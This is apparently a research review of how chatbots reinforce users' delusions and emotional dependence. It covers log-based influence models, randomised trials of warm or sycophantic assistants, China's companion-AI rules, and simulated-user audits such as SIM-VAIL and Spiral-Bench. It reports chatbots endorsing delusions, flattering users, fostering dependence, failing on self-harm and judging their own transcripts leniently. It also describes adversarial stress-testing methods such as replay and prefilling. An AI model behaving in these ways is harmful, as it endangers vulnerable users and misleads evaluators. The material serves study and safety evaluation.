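The largest influence was the chatbot's on itself. Averaged over all the logs, it added 1.08 to the log-odds of endorsing a delusion, compared with 0.39 for the user's influence on themselves, 0.38 for the chatbot's on the user and 0.25 for the user's on the chatbot. In about a quarter of messages, the chatbot's own earlier output multiplied the odds of another endorsement by at least 7.39, or two units of log-odds. With the average parameters, a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion in every reply has an 81% probability of doing so again, even if the user never has.

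The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel because people start a delusion and the chatbot sustains it. They conclude that the pressure on a chatbot to stay consistent with what it has already written did more to sustain delusions than flattery did. Most tests score a chatbot's reply to a simulated deluded user. This result suggests also testing whether a chatbot can correct itself after it has written something harmful.

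Other explanations are also hardest to exclude for the self-influence pathway. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations. A chatbot following such an instruction would endorse the same ideas across replies, and the model would count this as the chatbot's influence on itself rather than the influence of the user who pasted the text.

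### The worst case for an average user

The fitted parameters allow a worst-case calculation that the paper does not make. Suppose that every message from both sides endorses a delusion, and that the chatbot sends one reply per turn. Each running total then rises until decay cancels the new impulse, which happens at

z = 1/(e^λ − 1)

This gives 0.72 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 2.97 for the user's own. The log-odds are −2.87 + 1.27 × 0.72 + 1.01 × 2.97, or about 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 74%.

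| Earlier exchanges, all endorsing | Chance that the user's next message endorses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 or more | 74% |

The ceiling is 74% because the rule in the appendix multiplies the sum of the old total and the new impulse by e^(−λ), so each new impulse decays before it has any effect. If the newest impulse acted at full strength and decayed only afterwards, the ceiling would be 97%. Someone who took the strengths and half-lives from the results without checking the appendix could easily arrive at the higher figure.

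The bound also requires a cap on how many replies the chatbot may send in a row, because their impulses add up. The ceiling is 88% with two endorsing replies before each user message and 95% with three. Without a cap, there is no ceiling below 100%.

Most of the 74% depends on the user having endorsed the delusion in message after message, which the chatbot can encourage but can't control. If the chatbot has endorsed the delusion in every reply but the user never has, the user's next message has only a 12% chance of endorsing it. A fairer measure of the chatbot's influence lets it choose the worst replies while the user responds with the model's probabilities. By an approximate calculation, about 7% of an average user's messages endorse a delusion in the long run if the chatbot never does, and about 25% if it always does. Within the model, then, a bad chatbot can make the average user's delusional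 messages three to four times as common.

These numbers are for a user whose parameters are all average. The fitted model also estimates how much users differ, with standard deviations of 0.63 for the chatbot's influence on the user, 0.46 for the user's own influence and 1.10 for the baseline. If these estimates, which come from only 19 people, are right and the parameters are independent, as the model assumes, the ceilings for the middle 90% of users range from 13% to 98%. A bound that covered 19 users in 20 would therefore have to be about 98%, which is too high to guarantee much.

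The chatbot's influence can add at most 0.92 to the log-odds for a user with average parameters who receives one reply per turn. But by the model's estimate, it added more than 1.0 in 14.2% of the messages in the logs, because some participants were more susceptible than average or received several replies in a row.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling holds for conversations of any length, but it isn't a strong guarantee because it depends on influence fading unrealistically fast. With each message, the chatbot's influence on the user falls to 42% of its previous level, and the user's influence on themselves falls to 75%. After 20 exchanges nothing can get noticeably worse, so the model treats the first evening of a conversation like Brooks's the same as its third week. Recovery is also fast. If both sides stop endorsing the delusion when the user is at the 74% ceiling, the chance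 falls to about 10% within five messages. Chandra and colleagues' model errs in the opposite direction because its ideal user forgets nothing.

The model also resets every running total to zero at the start of each conversation. This happens often, because the median conversation in the collection has only 14 messages. In the model, a user who goes to bed convinced and opens a new chat in the morning returns to their baseline. The researchers gave each participant their own baseline, which would absorb some of a belief carried over between conversations, but it stays the same throughout that person's log. It therefore can't show a belief growing slowly from month to month, which is what a bound on long-term harm would most need to capture.

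Even an accurate ceiling would apply only to the next message. If the specification required that the user never endorse a delusion, a user with the average baseline of 5.4% would violate it within 20 messages about two times in three, and within 100 messages almost certainly, even if the chatbot never endorsed anything. A useful specification would have to limit something like the share of messages that endorse a delusion over a long period, and somebody would have to decide what share counts as harm.

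The labels don't settle that question, because they describe only what people write. A person can stop writing about a belief and still hold it, or keep up a role-play without believing it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports that some delusional conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and drifted into sincere belief, a change that a yes-or-no label on each message can easily miss. Holding a delusional belief is also not the same as coming to harm. The paper cites earlier research in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient hospitalised with psychotic features. The patients differed from the healthy adults in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed they were, and the model measures none of these directly.

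Nobody could fit a similar model to the most serious outcomes in these logs. Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message that the language model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69, fewer than one in 5,000 messages in the logs. The logs also contain no clinical assessments to compare them with.

### Prediction and cause

If the chatbot's last message helps predict the user's next one, the chatbot may have influenced the user, but both may also have been responding to the same thing, such as the topic of the conversation.

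An invented example shows how large the second effect can be. Each conversation is either about the user's theory throughout or about something else throughout, and both kinds are equally common. When the conversation is about the theory, 40% of the user's messages and 70% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion. Otherwise, the figures are 5% and 10%. Neither side influences the other. If the user's last message did not endorse a delusion, the chance that their next one will is 34% when the chatbot's reply endorsed one and 11% when it did not. The chance is three times as high after an endorsing reply, even though the reply has no influence on the user, because such replies are more common in conversations about the theory.

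The fitted model only partly controls for a shared topic. It includes the user's own earlier messages, but they are an imperfect guide to the topic, and the chatbot's messages add information about it. The observed dependence is therefore consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove that one exists, because the logs can't separate real influence from a shared topic. Real influence is plausible for other reasons, including experiments by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot told to argue for conspiracy theories changed people's minds.

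Errors in the labels make the problem harder. Random errors would mostly make influence look weaker than it is. But the language model labelled each message using a few preceding messages as context, so an endorsing reply from the chatbot might have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional too. Such errors would look exactly like influence. The 95% intervals are calculated as if every label were correct, so they are too narrow.

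Researchers can safely vary the chatbot's side of these conversations by replaying them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in the same collection and had other chatbots write the next reply for each, with the original history in place. Another language model judged whether each new reply showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. GPT-4o's replies did so in 50.3% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 15.6%, although both models continued conversations in which the original chatbot had often behaved this way. A chatbot's tendency to follow its own earlier output thus varies a great deal between models, and parameters fitted mostly to GPT-4o may not describe its successors.

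The replays also challenge the assumption that influence fades exponentially within a few messages. In the fitted model, less than 1% of a chatbot's influence on itself remains after 20 of its messages. Yet when the researchers added 100 earlier messages to the history, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, even after they adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. With 350 extra messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. A long history therefore affects a chatbot in some way that the model's four quickly fading totals don't capture. We don't yet know whether the same is true of users, because no user read the new replies.

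## Randomised trials that varied the assistant and measured the user

Unlike chat logs, a randomised trial can separate a chatbot's influence from the effect of a shared topic, because chance decides which assistant each person talks to. In the transition model, the groups therefore start with the same average hidden state x and meet the same average disturbances w, such as bad nights and family arguments. Apart from luck and unequal drop-out, any later difference between the group averages must come from u, the assistant's side of the conversation.

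### Assigned use and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

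None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these. The March 2025 version of the paper reported some significant differences, but the revised abstract does not. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for four weeks leaves people better or worse off than not using one.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, and this finding attracts more attention. But the amount of use was not randomised, and lonely people may simply chat more. A smaller result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) points the other way. Over seven days with an AI companion, loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages. Both associations may be real, since the products and periods differ. But a modeller who treated them as effects would conclude from the first that the assistant should end conversations early and from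 the second that it should prolong them.

The same caution applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which covers a much longer period than any of the trials. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, and reached only 439 of them again about 12 months later, losing nearly two-thirds of the original sample. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people.

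In trials that assign a companion chatbot, the result depends on what the comparison group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chatbot use with word games over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which some people texted a chatbot every day and others texted a randomly chosen human partner. Loneliness fell more among those with a human partner, but they had met that partner briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

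### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, come closest to supplying what a transition model needs, because they varied how strongly the assistant sought a relationship. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a language model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Adding it made Llama-3.1-70B warmer, more personal and more relationship-seeking, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They multiplied the vector by λ, which took five values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

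A steering vector is harder for the user to undo than a written instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. The steered chatbot's manner therefore stayed close to the one randomly assigned. However, steering towards relationship-seeking also made the model much more sycophantic, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from flattery rather than warmth.

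The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated UK policy. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. The table gives the average differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
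|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Relationship-seeking models also raised separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points. The topic affected reliance, the closest of these measures to dependence, about three times as much as the assistant's manner did.

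The dose-response curve for attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, apparently because people found the warmest model off-putting. With a curve like this, a worst-case calculation would have to check the middle of the range as well as the top. In the invented model of dependence, it had to check only the most encouraging reply, because that reply was always the worst. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, not far below the peak.

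Liking and attachment moved in different directions over the month. In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, and faster with the warmer ones, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. A user model with a single "attachment" state could not reproduce both trends.

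Mood improved briefly after conversations with warmer models, but a month of these conversations had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which includes loneliness (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average effect. At the end of the month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse among people who had discussed emotional topics than among those who had debated policy.

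The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if their two trends were pure noise, so the randomised comparison is more informative than the 23% figure. For every 23 people assigned a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking model also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

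### Sycophancy over one conversation and over three weeks

Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested the effects of a single conversation. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to take steps to repair it than people whose chatbot was not sycophantic. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the results. "Dependence" in the title refers to the stated intention to return, and the experiment did not track how people's use developed over time.

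*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The study randomly assigned them a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic group's preference for seeking advice from friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

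The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, yet people in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt more understood by them as the weeks went on. The change must therefore have built up in the users or in how they wrote, which is better evidence for a hidden state in the user than the chat logs could offer. The change in where people would turn for advice appeared early and then held steady. This plateau could come from an influence that fades quickly, because each new exposure soon only replaces what has faded, or from a one-off change of opinion that never fades.

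In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. So outside a trial, the user's state partly determines which assistant they use. A model that treats u as set by the assistant alone omits this feedback.

### Taking the assistant away

Trials may soon struggle to recruit adults who are new to chatbots, because most who will ever use them will have already started. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

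Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). If loneliness follows a bell curve, that difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

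Drop-out is one weakness of the trial. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the two-week group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. Drop-out alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because by a rough calculation the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed. A more serious weakness is that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness.

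This trial provides the most evidence on persistence because it surveyed people again two weeks after the ban ended. Among the 442 people who answered, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, if anything larger than before. The effect may have lasted because the user's latent state changes slowly, which would mean high persistence, or because AI use had not fully returned to normal. The two-week group reported using AI less than the other group after the ban, but usage records from 326 people showed no significant difference.

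The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, and unrelated to how much they used ChatGPT each day. This could mean that something accumulates over months or years of use. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since account age was not randomised.

### What one effect pins down

Kirk and colleagues' result for reliance shows that even a good trial falls well short of a transition model. They gave the questionnaire after the last conversation of each week. People discussing emotional topics scored 7.21 points higher on reliance than people debating policy in week 1, after 5 sessions, and 10.06 points higher in week 4, after 20 sessions.

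The simplest dynamic model has each session add b points to the gap, and lets a share a of the accumulated gap survive to the next session. It also needs a fixed gap c, present from the start. One of the reliance questions asks whether people acted on the AI's advice or used its information, which comes more naturally after a talk about sleep than after a debate about policy, so part of the gap may reflect the questions and not the users' states. After n sessions,

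gap(n) = c + b·(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a)

or c + b·n if a = 1. The trial supplies two numbers for three unknowns. Every row of this table reproduces both numbers, up to rounding.

| Persistence a | Added per session b | Fixed gap c | Gap after 5 sessions | Gap after 20 | Gap after a year (260 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 2.23 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 13 |
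| 0.99 | 0.21 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 26 |
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 56 |

The trial establishes the direction of the change and its size over these 15 sessions, but it is consistent with single-session effects that differ more than tenfold and with persistence values from 0.78 to 1. A specification that allowed a gap of at most 20 points would hold forever in the first two rows, but would fail after 104 sessions in the third and after 73 in the fourth.

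Knowing the gaps in weeks 2 and 3 would not help much. The rows for 0.99 and 1.00 differ by only 0.05 points in week 2, far too little to detect with about a thousand people in each group. The reported gaps also appear to come from a regression with a straight-line trend, which would hide any bend. A questionnaire after a four-week break would help more. If influence fades at the same rate while people are not using the AI, less than 1% of the accumulated gap would remain after 20 missed sessions with a persistence of 0.78, compared with 82% at 0.99.

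The researchers gave a separate group a single conversation and questioned them about a month later. The relationship-seeking models had no significant effect on that group's wish for AI companionship, but this does not show that the effect fades. In the group that had 20 sessions, the effect was 5.8 points. If every session contributed equally and nothing faded, one session would have produced about 0.3 points, which the study could not have detected.

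Other parts of the model would remain undetermined whatever the schedule of questionnaires. Everyone in the month-long study talked to the AI about once per weekday, so the study cannot show whether influence fades with each exchange or with each day. It also randomised participants once for the whole month, not separately for each reply. Within each group, replies still depended on what the user had just written, so the effect of one reply on the user's next state is as hard to isolate as it is in chat logs. Randomising the assistant's manner again for each session would come closer to isolating that effect. A difference between group averages also does not show how persistence varies from person to person, which a bound on harm to unusual users depends on.

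### Who and what the trials miss

Participants who took part for a month spent about 1.7 to 3.3 hours with the AI in total. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks. Using these trials to predict what happens to someone like him means extrapolating to around a hundred times the exposure they covered.

Severe outcomes are too rare for trials of this size to detect reliably. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm in a month, a trial with 2,028 people would have an 82% chance of including no cases. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and participants used it only to report technical problems. That is reassuring about the trial, but it is weak evidence about the rate of harm among millions of users.

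The people most at risk are also unlikely to be in these trials. Researchers can't ethically assign someone in a psychotic or suicidal crisis to a chatbot tuned to deepen attachment. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too dependent to accept the offer. The longest of these randomised comparisons ran for about five weeks, including follow-up, which is too short to measure effects that take years to appear.

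### China's rules on overdependence

China has begun regulating human-like AI services without waiting for better estimates. Five government agencies issued interim measures that came into force three months later, on 15 July 2026. According to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Much emotional use may fall outside that definition. Among the people in the UK trial who had already used AI for companionship or support, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used dedicated companions.

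The measures require providers to prevent addiction, carry out safety assessments, and give extra protection to minors and elderly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, and Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

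A duty to identify risks to a user implies something like an estimate of the user's state. But these summaries don't specify the level of dependence or distress at which a provider must act, or how to measure either. Going by the summaries alone, two providers could use quite different classifiers, flag different users, and both claim to comply.

The December 2025 draft would have required providers to alert users after two hours of continuous use, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Time spent is easy to audit, but it measures exposure rather than the user's condition. Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day, would have triggered the alert repeatedly, but it would never have reached the people in the UK trial, whose separation distress rose even though they used the assistant for at most 10 minutes a day.

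Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final measures for using a single criterion, apparently age, to decide which users are vulnerable, and propose adding mental state. That would bring the law closer to the hidden states in these models, but someone would have to specify which signs in a conversation are evidence of which mental state. Even the psychiatrist who read Brooks's chat and the therapist who treated him disagreed about his case.

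## Searching for harmful trajectories with simulated vulnerable users

A language model can play people whom trials have to exclude, such as someone in a psychotic crisis. Given a description of a vulnerable person, it writes that person's messages. The chatbot under test replies, the first model answers in character, and they continue for a set number of exchanges. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. Researchers can run hundreds of these conversations and look for trajectories, or courses of conversation, that end badly.

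### Thirty profiles and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Nour and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes a large test of this kind called SIM-VAIL. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". In this loop, a chatbot's apparently supportive replies strengthen the thinking behind the user's problem, which in turn invites more such replies.

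The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions. The intentions were to have a belief confirmed, come to depend on the chatbot, glorify symptoms, play symptoms down, get reassurance for avoiding things, and win support for a risky action. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. The chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Conversations averaged nearly eight exchanges and stopped after ten, or sooner if the model playing the user marked the test complete.

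Each profile is a short paragraph of instructions. In one, Weilnhammer and colleagues describe a user with paranoid psychosis who trusts almost nobody except the chatbot and seeks a secret alliance with it. They instruct the model playing the user to steer towards this aim without stating it, and explain that the goal is to test whether the chatbot accepts the role. The simulated user is therefore closer to the opponent in the worst-case game than to a typical patient, although an improvising language model may well miss the most harmful move available.

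SIM-VAIL's judge scored each conversation as a whole, and each exchange separately, from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including reinforcing distorted beliefs, encouraging dependence and responding poorly to signs of self-harm. All 13 rate the chatbot's conduct (u in the two equations), but none measures how distressed or deluded the simulated user has become (x).

### How the conversations developed

In at least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour. Only two of the 518 were among Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations. The other eight chatbots together gave such a reply in at least 72% of their conversations.

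According to the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, newer models did significantly better, and risk often emerged gradually as supportive replies reinforced the user's problem. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that concern was highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the choice of chatbot accounted for about twice as much of the variation in scores as the user's vulnerability did. The gaps between chatbots also varied across user profiles, so a single safety score per chatbot would hide those differences.

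A peer reviewer objected that rising scores do not prove a loop, because a chatbot might escalate regardless of what the user wrote. Weilnhammer and colleagues responded by going back to the first reply that scored 7 or more in each conversation, changing one message and letting the conversation run again. A calmer user message just before that point reliably produced a less concerning reply. In a second version, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply then scored 0.68 points lower than in a matched conversation without the replacement. The difference was still 0.63 points at the fourth reply and 0.42 at the fifth.

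A single better reply improves what follows, but by less than one point on a ten-point scale. Five exchanges are too few to tell whether the benefit fades, since the measured decline was not statistically significant.

The experiment provides less evidence about the other half of the loop, how the chatbot changes the user. After the safer reply, simulated users pushed slightly less hard towards their aim, by 0.12 points. This is difficult to interpret because they were still instructed to push. The researchers accept that a firm answer would need realistic simulated users and validated measures of how users behave.

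### How the doctors' ratings compared

To check the method, 27 doctors from the UK and US rated 375 of the exchanges. They gave the simulated messages an average of 4.14 out of 5 for realism. Their ratings of the chatbot's safety correlated at 0.49 with the judge's, and at 0.41 with each other's when two doctors rated the same exchange. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. However, only 104 exchanges had two raters, too few to show that the difference between the correlations is more than chance.

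The 0.41 is the more troubling number for anyone who wants a bound, because if doctors often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, the harmful set has no clear edge, and any count of how often a chatbot crosses it is uncertain. Agreement was much higher (0.73) with a psychiatrist who scored 270 whole conversations, but that psychiatrist was Weilnhammer, the study's lead author.

Language models also judge themselves leniently. When four of the tested chatbots acted as judges, they scored their own conversations an average of 0.9 points lower for concern than the other three did. For Grok 4, the gap was 1.76 points. The scores for whole conversations came from models that were not being tested, but the scores for single exchanges came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the tested chatbots. It scored itself only 0.21 points lower than the other judges did, which is too little to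 explain its good results.

### Giving the simulated user a state

*EmoAgent* (2025) comes closer to a latent-state model because it scores the simulated user. The language model playing the user answers clinical questionnaires in character: the PHQ-9 for depression, an inventory of delusional beliefs, and a scale for psychosis adapted for self-report. The simulated user's scores worsened in 34.4% of conversations with popular character-based chatbots. Another program steered these conversations towards sensitive subjects to expose weaknesses, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary chats cause harm.

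The scores are also hard to interpret. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, which the simulated user has not lived through, so the language model has to supply answers that seem to fit the persona and the transcript. A rise in the score means the model predicts that a person would feel worse after such a conversation. The prediction may be right, but it comes from a transition model that nobody has written down or fitted to measurements of people.

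*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) instead scripts the user's decline in advance. It develops 18 documented cases of harm, covering addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, into 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 wrote three to five user messages for each clinical stage, with symptoms that worsen from stage to stage. Such a script can test whether a chatbot notices that a user is deteriorating, but not whether the chatbot caused the deterioration, because the user gets worse however good the replies are.

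### Twenty exchanges on the ChatGPT website

The AI researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, an earlier and simpler test, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the open-source model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 exchanges each. At launch, The Decoder reported safety scores above 86 for GPT-5 and o3, compared with 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528.

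Such scores depend on which users the researchers simulate. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the personas in Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). Hua concluded that the model was susceptible to Spiral-Bench's seeker but not to his own personas.

Scores also depend on how the tester reaches the chatbot. Nearly all tests, including SIM-VAIL, use the programming interface (API), whereas most people use a website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 14 opening prompts from Spiral-Bench with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website. Research assistants copied the messages across by hand, and two of them graded every reply.

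GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse on the website, so API results can't be corrected by a fixed factor. Moore and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they replayed real users' conversations. GPT-4o's rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3% in the replays, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which were also with GPT-4o. They expected some difference because they had selected harmful conversations, but they suspect that features of the original product, such as memory of earlier chats, also contributed.

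In the 20-exchange conversations on the website, the two models referred the user to help about equally often overall, but at different points. GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, peaking at the fourth exchange, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is better suited to a user who is getting worse.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with Spiral-Bench's from mid-August, which came from the same API endpoint. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one, but by October protective behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin. Because the endpoint's name had not changed, a developer or regulator relying on the August result would have had no warning that it was out of date.

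Developers have records of far more conversations than academics and can test their products directly, but outsiders can check little of this work. Kirgis and colleagues say that independent evaluators have to take the companies' public reports at face value. They also cite a lawsuit against OpenAI whose plaintiffs use GPT-5's system card, the safety document published with the model, to argue that the company's testing was inadequate. Academics and developers share one method, the replay technique used by Moore and colleagues, who note that it is also known as prefilling and cite Anthropic's December 2025 post on users' wellbeing for the term.

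### What a search can prove

A harmful trajectory in one of these tests shows that the tested version of the chatbot can give a harmful reply to messages that a person could type. Because the user is simulated, a rise in the user's distress shows only that the simulation can produce it.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because the profiles can't cover every kind of vulnerable user. The results show at least some of the kinds of failure that exist, but they don't measure how often those failures occur. The University of Oxford warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

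A search that finds no harm supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the runs are independent and each has probability p of ending in harm. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The table shows the limit that tests of various sizes could support if every run were clean. None of the named tests was clean overall.

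| Clean runs | Test of that size | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One chatbot with one SIM-VAIL profile | 63% |
| 14 | One model through one interface in Kirgis and colleagues | 19% |
| 30 | One chatbot on Spiral-Bench | 9.5% |
| 90 | One chatbot with all SIM-VAIL profiles | 3.3% |
| 810 | All of SIM-VAIL | 0.37% |
| 30,000 | None of these | 0.01% |

To claim that harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without harm, 37 times SIM-VAIL's total. If harm occurs in one run, the developer needs about 47,000. After repairing the fault, the developer has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different chatbot. The count also has to restart after an unannounced update like the one Kirgis and colleagues seem to have detected.

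The formula also assumes that each run draws a user at random from the population. Running each of SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles 1,000 times would produce 30,000 conversations. If none showed harm, the result would put an upper bound on the average rate of harm across those 30 profiles, but not on the rate for other kinds of user.

Even a perfect sample would not give a worst-case bound. Suppose a user sends one of two kinds of message at each exchange, and only one sequence of 20 messages leads to harm. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and 30,000 random runs would miss the harmful one 97% of the time. The tester could then correctly conclude that harm occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000, but not that it can't occur. A search guided by the results of earlier runs might find the sequence much sooner, but its runs would not be independent, so 3/n would not apply.

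The search can also miss harm because its simulated conversations are too short. For the invented user with a persistence of 0.95, harm first becomes reachable at exchange 25, so even a million runs of 10 or 20 exchanges would miss it.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Most direct comparisons between simulated and real users come from ordinary tasks. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing someone who searches for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier scored 0.88 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers tried to close the gap with better prompts, such as an instruction to be terse and a set of real messages to imitate, but the classifier's score for whole sessions stayed at 0.85 or above.

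In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too wordy, too polite and too ready to volunteer information. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards narrowing it.

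The doctors' high realism ratings for SIM-VAIL are compatible with these findings, because each doctor saw one message at a time and judged whether a real person might have written it. Each message can pass that test even if the messages together misrepresent the population, for example because every simulated patient is articulate and open about their symptoms. Language models seem particularly bad at playing people who say little, like some of the high-risk patients Morrin and colleagues described.

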